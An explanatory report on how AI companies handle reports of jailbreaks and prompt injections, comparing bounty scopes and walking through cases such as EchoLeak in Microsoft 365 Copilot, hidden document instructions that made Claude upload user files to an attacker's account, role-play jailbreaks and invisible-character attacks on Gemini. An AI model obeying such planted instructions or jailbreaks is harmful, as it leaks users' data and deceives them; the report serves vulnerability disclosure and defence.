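# How AI companies respond to reported jailbreaks and prompt injections

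## How software flaws are reported, and what jailbreaks and prompt injections are

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model so that it does what its safeguards should prevent. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. Academics, security researchers and ordinary users keep finding both, and some of them tell the vendor. In this report, "vendor" means the company that makes or sells the model or the product built on it, and "reporter" means anyone who tells the vendor about a jailbreak or prompt injection.

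Vendors handle these reports largely with methods from software security. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes reports through HackerOne, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, takes them through Bugcrowd. Both are platforms for bug bounties, programmes that pay for valid reports of flaws. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared those two channels with ten other systems for reporting AI flaws and found that they differ in the information they request and in what counts as a flaw. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know the channels existed.

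### One software bug from report to publication

Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor about a flaw first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. It aims to get a remedy to the people who run the software before attackers learn of the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated such cases since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists the phases as discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation (the vendor's first check, often called triage), remediation, public awareness and deployment.

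A flaw in sudo, disclosed in 2025, shows how software flaws are reported. Sudo is a Linux program that lets ordinary users run chosen commands with the powers of root, the account that controls the whole machine. The administrator keeps a list, the sudoers file, of who may run what. *Vulnerability advisory* (Mirch, 2025), a notice from the security firm Stratascale, describes a way around the list. A seldom-used sudo option runs a command inside a directory of the user's choice, as if that directory were the top of the file system. From version 1.9.14, released in June 2023, sudo entered that directory before it finished checking the user's permission. Users could plant a configuration file there that made sudo load their own code and run it as root, even if the sudoers file did not list them.

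Mirch sent a private report to Todd Miller, who maintains sudo, on 1 April 2025. Two days later Mirch asked whether it had arrived, and Miller acknowledged it the same day. The flaw was easy to reproduce because Mirch had confirmed it on two Linux distributions, noted the exact versions, and had a short script that anyone with such a machine could run to see the same result. Mirch asked for a public identifier on 7 April and received one the next day. Mirch then asked for news of the patch four times between 23 April and 4 June, and Miller proposed a fix on 9 June. Mirch checked it a day later and suggested a timetable for publication. The patch went to the maintainers of Linux distributions on 23 June. Both sides published on 30 June, 90 days after the first report, although the timeline includes no fixed deadline. In *CVE-2025-32463*, Miller (2025) set out the cause, the affected versions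 and the fixed one, and thanked Mirch by name.

The identifier, CVE-2025-32463, comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each vulnerability a unique name and ties it to specific versions of code, according to *Vulnerabilities*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database. That page defines a vulnerability as a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that damages confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited, and adds that mitigation "typically involves coding changes". The programme's glossary, as quoted by VulDB, another vulnerability database, also covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A misbehaving language model fits the glossary's wording much more easily, and Longpre and colleagues define an AI flaw in nearly the same words, adding safety to security. CVE disclosures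 passed 100,000 in 2026 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, and scores of 9.0 or higher are "critical". The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-32463* (2025), gives the sudo flaw 9.3. The score is based on a short set of fixed questions. For the sudo flaw, the attacker must already have access to the machine, but the attack is simple, requires no special privileges and no action by anyone else, and does high damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The base score describes the flaw itself and does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting it.

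On 29 September 2025, three months after the patch came out, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. Willis (2025) wrote for Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero that a flaw is fixed for a user only once that user has downloaded and installed the update.

Researchers set disclosure deadlines because a vendor might otherwise delay acting on a report. From 2021, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to produce a fix and, if they met that deadline, 30 more for users to install it. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced a simpler rule on 13 November 2026. The team now publishes 90 days after the report whether or not a fix exists, and the period drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich argues that language models help attackers find the same bugs sooner and work out an exploit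 from a patch almost at once, so secrecy protects users less than it did. The cut is gradual because vendors warned that a sudden one would expose users to unfixed flaws, and that some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they knew they would miss.

Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, starting on 1 January 2027. The policy covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, not reports about Claude. Its reasoning is close to Project Zero's, except on severity. Silvanovich holds that a bug's severity doesn't affect whether attackers will discover it, so every bug gets the same time. Anthropic will also negotiate over flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those that require a change to a technical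 specification.

### What the procedure takes for granted

The sudo report went through because four things were true of it.

- Sudo has a defined correct behaviour. If the sudoers file gives a user no rights and the user becomes root anyway, nobody has to debate whether something went wrong.
- The failure was repeatable. The same script on the same version produced the same result, and Mirch could use it again to test the patch.
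- One vendor was responsible. Distributors had to pass the fix on, but Miller could write it once for everybody.
- The patch removed the flaw. Miller took out the 2023 change, and sudo stopped entering the user's directory during the permission check.

Ordinary software does not always meet these conditions. Willis describes flaws in chips and their drivers that the supplier has fixed, but whose fixes have not yet been adopted by the companies that build products on top. Silvanovich says that determining whether a bug is fixed "has always been challenging and somewhat unresolved", particularly for code that the vendor never ships to users. Project Zero used to argue with vendors about this several times for a single bug, but under the new policy the answer no longer affects the publication date. Most commercial AI models run on the vendor's own servers, which makes it harder for outsiders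 to check a repair.

All four assumptions are less reliable for language models. Nothing like the sudoers file lists everything a chatbot may say. The same prompt can produce a different answer on the next attempt. A version number is also not enough to identify what to test. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version, the route by which the reporter reached it (a website, a programming interface or another company's product) and the reporter's location. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name. Some flaws affect many companies' models at once, and the reporter has to notify each company separately because companies do not share the reports they receive by default. Flaws are also hard to patch because of the way a model takes in text.

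### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, and produces its answer by repeatedly predicting the next one. A chatbot user sees only the conversation, but the model receives more. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) lists the model's inputs as a system message with the developer's instructions, the exchange so far, descriptions of any tools the model can call, the results of those calls, and any web pages, emails or documents the product has fetched. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, including any labels that mark where each part begins.

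Older systems had the same problem and solved it by separating commands from data. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the telephone network once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to it. A redesign that became standard in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into, say, a name field on a website and the database executes it. Programmers now use parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database cannot run the input as a command.

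*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argues that models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in the December 2025 piece that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to give instructions priority over text that merely looks like instructions, or they can mark which passages are data. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed a ranking that puts the developer's rules above the user's requests and both above third-party text. Rijo calls this ranking "a preference, not a partition", and both methods add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

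David C suggests a different comparison, with the "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Sudo had this flaw in 2025, and a change to its code fixed it. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", and that its developers can reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack but cannot rule one out.

### Jailbreaks and the two kinds of prompt injection

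People often use these terms loosely. They are easiest to separate by asking who attacks and who suffers.

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the rules that the vendor has built into the model. For example, a pupil might get a homework helper trained never to swear to do so by asking it to play a foul-mouthed pirate. That harms nobody, but a jailbreak that produces advice on building a weapon gives the user what they wanted and puts people who never used the product at risk. Role-play is among the oldest techniques. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), also describes a gradual approach, in which each request looks harmless while the conversation drifts towards the forbidden subject, and an automated one, in which AI systems rephrase a request until some version succeeds. It notes that developers have blocked one famous role-play prompt, but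 that role-play in general can still work, especially in combination with other methods. Vendors care a great deal about whether a jailbreak is universal, meaning that one technique unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, or narrow, meaning that it unlocks a single behaviour.

Direct prompt injection also comes from the user, but it targets the developer who built an application on the model. It can stop the developer's tool from doing its job or make it reveal its confidential instructions. The problem became public in September 2022, when the data scientist Riley Goodside showed that a line of text could make a model abandon its instructions to translate. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking. Rijo counts getting past a content rule as a direct injection, and one message can override both the developer's instructions and the vendor's safeguards. The first known report of the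 problem followed the custom for software flaws. A company named Preamble told OpenAI privately in May 2022, four months before Goodside's post.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't use the system directly but places instructions in material that the model will read on someone else's behalf. David C gives the case of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. The victims are the other applicants and the recruiter, who has done nothing unusual. This variety most resembles an ordinary software flaw, with an outside attacker and an innocent user. In June 2025, a flaw of this type in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, received a CVE identifier and a score of 9.3, the same as the sudo bug. It let an attacker extract data by sending one crafted email.

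### Refusals and classifiers

A vendor has two ways to stop a model from giving a forbidden answer. GAO distinguishes safeguards that developers build into a system from additional software that protects it, such as filters on users' instructions or a second AI model that looks for attacks.

Refusals are a built-in safeguard. Developers train the model to decline some requests and strengthen this behavior with human feedback on its answers. The model generates a refusal by predicting tokens, as it does everything else it writes, so a change of wording or setting can lead it to comply instead. A classifier is a separate automated system that examines the request, the answer or both, and blocks what it flags as dangerous, whether or not the model refuses.

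Suppose the homework helper relies on both the model's own refusals and a classifier. The pirate game gets the model to write the swear word, but the classifier reads the reply and withholds it. The reporter can fairly say that the model broke its rule, and the vendor can fairly say that the safeguards worked, since the pupil never saw the word. The argument changes if the vendor sells the same model elsewhere without the classifier, or if the model would have refused but the classifier blocked the request first. A reporter may see only that no answer came back and be unable to tell which safeguard was responsible.

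So a report about a model raises questions that Mirch hardly had to consider. Is it within the vendor's scope, the published list of what it accepts as a valid report? (Google's programme, for example, sends complaints about forbidden content to a separate channel.) Can the vendor reproduce the failure, and how often must it happen to count? Did the output give anyone a dangerous ability that they could not easily have got elsewhere? How serious is the failure, on a scale that suits models better than CVSS? Can the vendor fix it, and how would the reporter know? If the vendor does not reply, or says there is nothing to fix, when may the reporter publish?

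## Which reports vendors accept

Vendors reject many jailbreak reports as out of scope. If a vendor excludes jailbreaks, the person doing triage can close a report without trying the prompt, even if the prompt works every time and produces a dangerous answer. A July 2024 version of OpenAI's bounty page listed its exclusions between two all-caps instructions to stop and read. Jailbreaks came first, followed by "getting the model to say bad things to you". OpenAI did not take such reports through Bugcrowd and did not pay for them.

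The wording of a report also affects whether vendors accept it. Suppose an attacker hides text in a web page, and an AI assistant that reads the page sends the user's files to the attacker. The reporter could call this a prompt injection or unauthorised access to a customer's data. Both descriptions are accurate, but vendors are more likely to accept a report that uses the second.

### The policies of 264 vendors

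Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports. They took their sample from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market research firm, and merged entries for the same company. The sample includes developers of large models, makers of AI applications and sellers of data-science platforms, but not companies that only put a chatbot on their website. For each vendor, the researchers looked for a reporting policy on the main bounty platforms, through search engines and in security.txt files, which websites use to tell people where to report flaws. They then checked the company's own site.

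Of the companies sampled, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel that could be found, not even an email address. About 40% ran a bug bounty, and 16% had a vulnerability disclosure policy, which accepts reports without promising payment. Another 21 gave only a contact address.

That left 168 documents to analyse. The researchers sorted the contents of each into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and legal terms, and searched for mentions of AI. Only 48 vendors, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI flaws or products. The researchers divided the relevant text from those 48 into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One researcher labelled the rest.

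The table gives the number of policies that accept or exclude some of the flaws they name.

| Type of flaw | Accept | Exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failure of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (stealing the model or its design) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

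The paper's counts are more reliable than its percentages, which differ slightly between passages. The counts are small, with only 11 policies mentioning jailbreaking, but the pattern is clear. Vendors readily accept reports of a flaw when the policy names the damage to a system, such as a stranger reading a customer's data. They are less consistent about reports of attack techniques, and they reject most reports about what the model wrote.

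Piao and colleagues also recorded the reasons that vendors gave for excluding AI flaws:

- Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact. Asana, which makes project-management software, excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact".
- Seven regarded the supposed attack as normal behaviour for a model.
- Five objected that reporters could not reproduce the failure consistently.
- Four considered the risk low. GitHub, for instance, accepts it as a trade-off between security and usability.
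- Two, including OpenAI, argued that they could not patch the flaw.

People who report ordinary bugs would recognise most of these objections, because bounty programmes have always wanted evidence of an effect. The last objection is the most specific to AI models, and only two vendors relied on it.

The study sorts the 264 vendors into three groups, one of which is the 46 "proactive" vendors that explain how they treat AI reports. Nine of these 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and describe what qualifies. Another 29 add AI products or flaws to their ordinary lists, and the other eight, including OpenAI at the time, send AI issues to a separate channel without rewards. Proactive vendors may still refuse jailbreaks, as Google and Anthropic do in their main programmes.

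The 115 "silent" vendors accept reports of some kind but have not updated their policies for AI. Of these, 49 use a bounty platform whose submission form offers AI categories, so a reporter can select prompt injection without knowing whether the vendor wants such reports. The remaining 103 are "restrictive", a label that suits the seven that reject AI reports outright better than the 96 with no reporting channel, many of which may be young companies that have never considered the question. The figures are slightly inconsistent. A policy has to mention AI to exclude it, so 46 plus seven makes 53 vendors whose policies mention AI, not 48.

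A vendor may accept reports of AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them. Cursor, a coding tool, has such a policy, but the company has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. The study covers only what vendors publish, not how they treat the reports they receive, and ten of the bounties were private. Its data end in August 2025, before Google and OpenAI rewrote their rules.

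Policies had been changing quickly until then. The researchers found 205 AI-related edits by 46 vendors since 2018. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor put its AI product out of scope. At least 20 companies made changes in 2024. Of 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

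### Google's rules

Google (2023) published its first detailed criteria for AI reports on 26 October 2023. They depended largely on whether the attack had a victim. A prompt injection qualified if the victim could not see it and it changed the victim's account or property, or if it entered a tool whose output was used for decisions that directly affected other users. Jailbreaks that produced forbidden content "in your own session" did not qualify, and neither did factually wrong answers. Tampering with a model's training data qualified only if the model's output then changed a victim's account or data.

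Under a separate rule, Google excluded reports of using an AI product to do something harmful that other tools already made possible. Its examples were finding a bug that existing software could find and getting an answer that was already online.

Brown and Jaycox (2024) of Google, in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks from the company's bug bounty program. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact on users hard to assess. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, so stopping them all may be impossible. Brown and Jaycox acknowledged that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" and that researchers kept asking Google to include them. They planned grants for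 selected researchers to study jailbreaks.

The programme received more than 140 reports about generative AI in its first year and paid out over $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, close to the rate across Google's reward programmes. Brown and Jaycox do not break the figure down by type of flaw.

Google replaced these rules in October 2025 with a dedicated reward programme for AI. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues are out of scope. Eligible attacks include those that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, or extract a model's parameters. The top reward is $20,000, for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as the AI features in Google Search.

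Google appears to have stopped treating prompt injection as a flaw in itself, but to still pay for reports of the harm it causes. The exclusion of prompt injections would reverse the 2023 policy if read literally, but an injection that makes an assistant leak a victim's email also falls into one of the paid categories. A reporter who demonstrates a leak therefore has a much better chance of being paid than one who shows only that a model obeyed a hidden instruction.

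The reason for excluding content had also changed. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) directed content complaints to each product's feedback function because it records the user's context and the model version, both of which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. Kotsovinos and Flynn did not repeat the argument about the user's own session.

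### OpenAI's two bounties

OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its bug bounty when it launched the program in 2023. TechTarget quoted the company as explaining that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs" and that fixing them often takes substantial research. OpenAI accepted content issues only if they had an additional security impact that it could verify directly, and it directed all others to a separate form for feedback on model behaviour.

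On 25 March 2026, OpenAI opened a second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for serious risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent (a product that acts on the user's behalf), if the attack succeeds at least half the time. It also covers other harmful actions by agents, outputs that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and ways around account bans.

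OpenAI still treats jailbreaks as out of scope, such as those that make a model use rude language or return information that is easy to find with a search engine. It may make exceptions for flaws that offer a direct path to user harm and that it can address with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition is hard for a jailbreak to meet, because OpenAI originally objected that such issues have no discrete fix.

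The new programme pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. A report can earn that only if it describes a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommends steps or mitigations, and OpenAI still decides the amount. DIGIT found two rewards averaging $500 in the first few days, but that is too early to show how the programme works. For security flaws, OpenAI pays a base reward of up to $100,000 for an exceptional critical finding, and bonuses it announced in November 2026 can bring the total to $172,000, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

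*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises OpenAI for not showing which safety reports it accepts or why. Low payouts could mean that the products are robust, that few people are looking or that the company interprets the rules narrowly. The post describes the first explanation as the most likely but says outsiders cannot check it.

OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks, but only in private programmes. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that made ChatGPT agent answer all of OpenAI's ten biological and chemical safety questions from an empty chat, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. Participants needed an invitation and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and all communications. In July 2026, OpenAI made its biology bounty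 permanent and doubled the main reward to $50,000.

### Anthropic's bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic divides reports in a similar way. In May 2026, it closed its older disclosure programme and moved security reports to a public bounty. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and Anthropic gives an email address for reporting those instead.

Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks through a separate series of programmes. Its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (2024) announced the first, which offered up to $15,000 for attacks on unreleased safeguards. A jailbreak was universal if it made the model answer a set number of specific harmful questions. The questions covered cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000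 and dropped cybersecurity.

The current programme, described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, focuses on biological threats. It pays up to $35,000, depending on how detailed and accurate the harmful answers are. The maximum has more than doubled since 2024, while the range of subjects has narrowed.

The programme tests Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate systems that screen conversations for weapons-related content. A prompt that overcomes Claude's own refusal on a subject the classifiers do not cover would therefore earn nothing, even if it worked reliably. Applicants need Anthropic's approval to join. Anyone can submit a universal jailbreak concerning biological threats, including one found on social media, through the form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page, but the page mentions no reward.

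### Selling a report to 0DIN

Reporters can also sell some excluded jailbreaks to 0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. 0DIN pays for flaws in other companies' models. In June 2026, its *Program Scope* listed dozens of models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

0DIN pays between $500 and $1,000 for a jailbreak that gets past a model's safeguards, and can pay $15,000 for extracting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). It does not buy jailbreaks of Claude that produce information about illicit substances, and for several other models it also rejects copyright violations. 0DIN can pay a reporter whom the vendor turned away, but only the vendor can change the model.

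### Whether a jailbreak affects only its user

Google's own-session argument resembles a common rule in web security. Bounty programmes often reject flaws that people can exploit only against themselves, for instance by pasting hostile code into their own browser. The rule makes sense when a pupil gets a homework helper to swear, because the pupil asked for the swearing and nobody else sees it.

The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session doesn't work for weapons advice. The user is the attacker, and can copy the advice or act on it to harm people outside the conversation. The sudo flaw also shows that where an attack happens is a poor test. An attacker exploited it from their own account on the machine, but it was critical because it gave them powers that the administrator had withheld. Similarly, the test for a jailbreak should be whether it gives the user a dangerous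 ability they did not already have.

Brown and Jaycox claimed only that the impact was hard to assess, and it often is. Instructions do no harm until someone follows them, and a vendor can't easily tell whether that person would succeed. But OpenAI and Anthropic have found a workable method for biology. They write a fixed set of dangerous questions and offer tens of thousands of dollars for techniques that get the model to answer them, even though each tester works alone in their own session. Anthropic also grades the answers.

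Google's other two objections are stronger. A fixed set of questions can show that a jailbreak works, but not whether two prompts exploit the same weakness. Paying for one jailbreak also doesn't reduce the supply of others. These are good reasons to limit what a bounty pays for, especially if anyone can produce endless variations of the same prompt, but they don't show that a jailbreak harms only its user.

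Google's rule about what other tools already make possible is more useful. It is based on uplift, the capability an output gives an attacker beyond what they could get elsewhere. The rule would exclude a report of a chatbot repeating a dangerous fact from an encyclopaedia, but admit a report of one giving advice that goes well beyond anything a search would find. Under the 2023 criteria, though, a jailbreak that passed this test would still have failed because it took place in the user's own session.

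The private bounties also exclude some dangerous jailbreaks because they don't meet the definition of universal. A jailbreak that reliably produces one dangerous answer, or that works on cyberattacks but not on biology, can still put outsiders at risk. People who find one can usually report it to Anthropic only through the email address. OpenAI might make an exception in its Safety Bug Bounty, but the program's wording refers to harm to users, and it is unclear whether that includes people who have never used the product.

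### Feedback forms and security channels

The feedback button is the easiest way for a user to report a dangerous chatbot answer. It requires no application or written proof, and in Google's products it attaches the technical details that the safety teams need. The report also goes to people who can retrain the model. OpenAI gave the same reason for its separate form in 2024, saying its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

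People who report through a security channel are offered more in return than people who send content reports. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a security report within three business days, tell the reporter if it confirms the flaw, try to keep them informed, and credit them publicly if they agree. It makes no such commitments next to its email address for jailbreaks. In 2024, OpenAI promised a detailed explanation to security researchers whose reports it downgraded. Someone who sends a content report may never find out if it changes how a model behaves.

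People who report security flaws accept limits on when they can disclose them. Anthropic asks them not to reveal a flaw until it has given written confirmation. OpenAI's 2024 terms required reporters to keep flaws confidential until the company authorised publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Google pays only reporters who give it time to fix a flaw before they publish, though Brown and Jaycox say "we buy bugs, not silence".

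The private jailbreak bounties are much stricter about disclosure. Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* agree not to disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has resolved it. In coordinated disclosure, secrecy normally ends with a fix or a deadline. Anthropic has reason to be cautious, since a published jailbreak might help people look for similar ones. But the agreement also prevents outsiders from learning what testers found and whether the fix worked.

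Policies that mention AI are also more likely to include a safe harbour, which is a vendor's promise not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of these policies and 18% of the others. The gap probably reflects the maturity of the programmes, because policies that mention AI are also more detailed in most other ways. For example, 65% of them include commitments about response times, compared with 31% of the rest.

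A safe harbour clause may not protect someone testing for jailbreaks. OpenAI's 2024 terms did explicitly cover research on model issues, even though the bounty excluded them. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of February 2025, Anthropic promised not to pursue legal action over good-faith research that followed the policy, but it excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from the vulnerabilities covered. It welcomed jailbreak reports by email but did not say whether the promise applied to them. The promise also covered only legal action, so it did not guarantee that testers would keep their accounts.

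These differences affect a large share of publicly reported problems. Piao and colleagues examined about 320 incidents involving vendors in their study from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accept such issues as vulnerabilities. The database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overstates the share of visible content failures compared with security flaws that companies fix quietly. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track these issues through dedicated safety channels and give outside researchers enough data to study the harm, though they do not argue that bounties should cover all of them.

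## Prompt injection against products that act for a user

Vendors are most willing to treat a prompt injection as a security flaw when it affects a product that can open a user's files or act on their accounts. When such a product leaks data, the user is plainly a victim, the reporter can show what leaked, and the vendor can identify which barrier failed. Even so, vendors have rejected several such reports, and some vendors later changed their minds.

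### EchoLeak, from report to fix

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's emails, files and chats and passing the results to a language model. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI products, found a flaw that let an outsider extract this data by sending one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak. *EchoLeak*, a paper by Reddy and Gujral, describes the attack as the first real-world prompt injection that needed no click from the victim.

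*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack worked. The email contained instructions worded as if for the employee, so Microsoft's injection classifier let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, Copilot retrieved the email along with genuine company material. The model followed the email's instructions to pick out sensitive information and put it in the web address of an image. Browsers fetch images automatically, so displaying the answer sent the information to the attacker. Microsoft had also restricted outside links and the sites from which Copilot's page could load images, but the researchers got around both.

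Ravia's comparison is close to David C's confused deputy, since the attack used an email from outside the company to exploit the model's access to internal files. The attack chain also relied on ordinary web flaws, such as the gap in the image restriction. A vendor can fix those flaws in code even if the model still follows the email's instructions.

Aim contacted Microsoft's security team in January. Microsoft reserved a CVE identifier on 9 April. According to Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, Microsoft attempted a first fix that month but discovered further problems in May (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May. Aim waited for a complete fix and published on 11 June, the day the CVE record became public.

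Gruss said five months was "on the (very) high side" for such a flaw. The sudo report took 90 days. Gruss attributed part of the delay to finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining a new kind of problem to them. Customers had nothing to install, because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers. Microsoft said it had dealt with the flaw before it affected any customer, and Aim knew of no victims.

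GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists two severity scores for EchoLeak: 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both judged that the attack was simple, worked over a network, required no account and seriously damaged confidentiality. Both also judged that it required no action from the victim, so they did not count asking Copilot an ordinary question as taking part in the attack. Only Microsoft judged that the damage spread beyond the flawed component and that the attacker could alter anything, an effect it rated as low.

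The CVE record lists the product but no version number, so customers cannot use it to check whether their copy is safe, as sudo users can. Otherwise, EchoLeak followed the normal procedure. The reporter kept quiet until the fix, the vendor credited the reporter, and the flaw received a public identifier and score. Microsoft has used the same procedure since. In 2026 it issued CVE-2026-24301 for another set of Copilot flaws that could leak sensitive data, and patched them on its servers, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

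### Data theft through Claude's file interface

Anthropic rejected a similar report within an hour, according to security researcher Johann Rehberger in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. Claude can run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that by default could contact only a short list of approved sites. One of them was Anthropic's programming interface, which lets customers upload files to their accounts. Instructions that Rehberger hid in a document made Claude save the user's last conversation to a file and upload it to the attacker's account. The sandbox checked that the data was going to Anthropic, but not whose account would receive it.

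The attack worked on the first attempt, but Claude then refused repeatedly, and Rehberger had to rework the document to make the attack reliable. He reported it through HackerOne on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report as "explicitly out of scope", saying it considered this a model safety issue. Rehberger replied in the blog post that the default network setting created a security flaw, and he distinguished security, which protects against adversaries, from safety, which protects against accidents.

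On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that data theft of this kind was in scope and that it should not have closed the report. Rehberger describes the explanation as a "process hiccup". According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic reversed its decision after Rehberger had published the attack. The case had a victim and a working demonstration of stolen data, and Anthropic's policy covered it. The mistake was in the triage, which seems to have classified the report by the model's behaviour instead of by what happened to the user's data.

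According to the security firm PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged the flaw Rehberger reported but did not fix it. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work, PromptArmor showed that a hidden instruction could make the agent upload a user's files by the same route. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes the theft of a loan estimate containing personal and financial details. The firm demonstrated this on Haiku, a smaller Claude model, and then achieved a similar theft on Opus 4.5, which was better at resisting injections.

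Rehberger had proposed letting the sandbox contact only the logged-in user's account, a remedy that did not depend on the model's judgement. Anthropic made a roughly similar change in another case. Willison (2026) describes an attack in which a website led Claude through a series of links that spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the flaw itself, but it fixed it by stopping Claude's web tool from following links in the pages it fetched.

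### Hidden characters in Gemini

Viktor Markopoulos of the security firm FireTail reported to Google in September 2025 that its Gemini assistant would read characters that are invisible on screen, according to Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini*. Google turned down the report because the attack deceived a person and did not make the product do anything.

*ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by vict0ni, describes the demonstration, which used a calendar invitation. The user saw an ordinary meeting, but Gemini read hidden text, named a false organiser and gave the user a link the attacker had chosen. The user did not have to accept the invitation for this to happen.

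Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (tricking people) and that a change "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". FireTail then published its findings. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that the technique also worked on Grok and DeepSeek, but not on ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude.

Google has some grounds for this position. No data left the account, and a user still had to believe the false details and act on them. Google had responded the same way to a similar Gemini report in May 2024, classing it as an "Abuse Risk" and saying a day later that it would not fix the issue for the time being. WithSecure's *When your AI Assistant has an evil twin*, which describes that case, accepts that Google's safeguards already blocked the most serious data theft and that social engineering is hard to stop.

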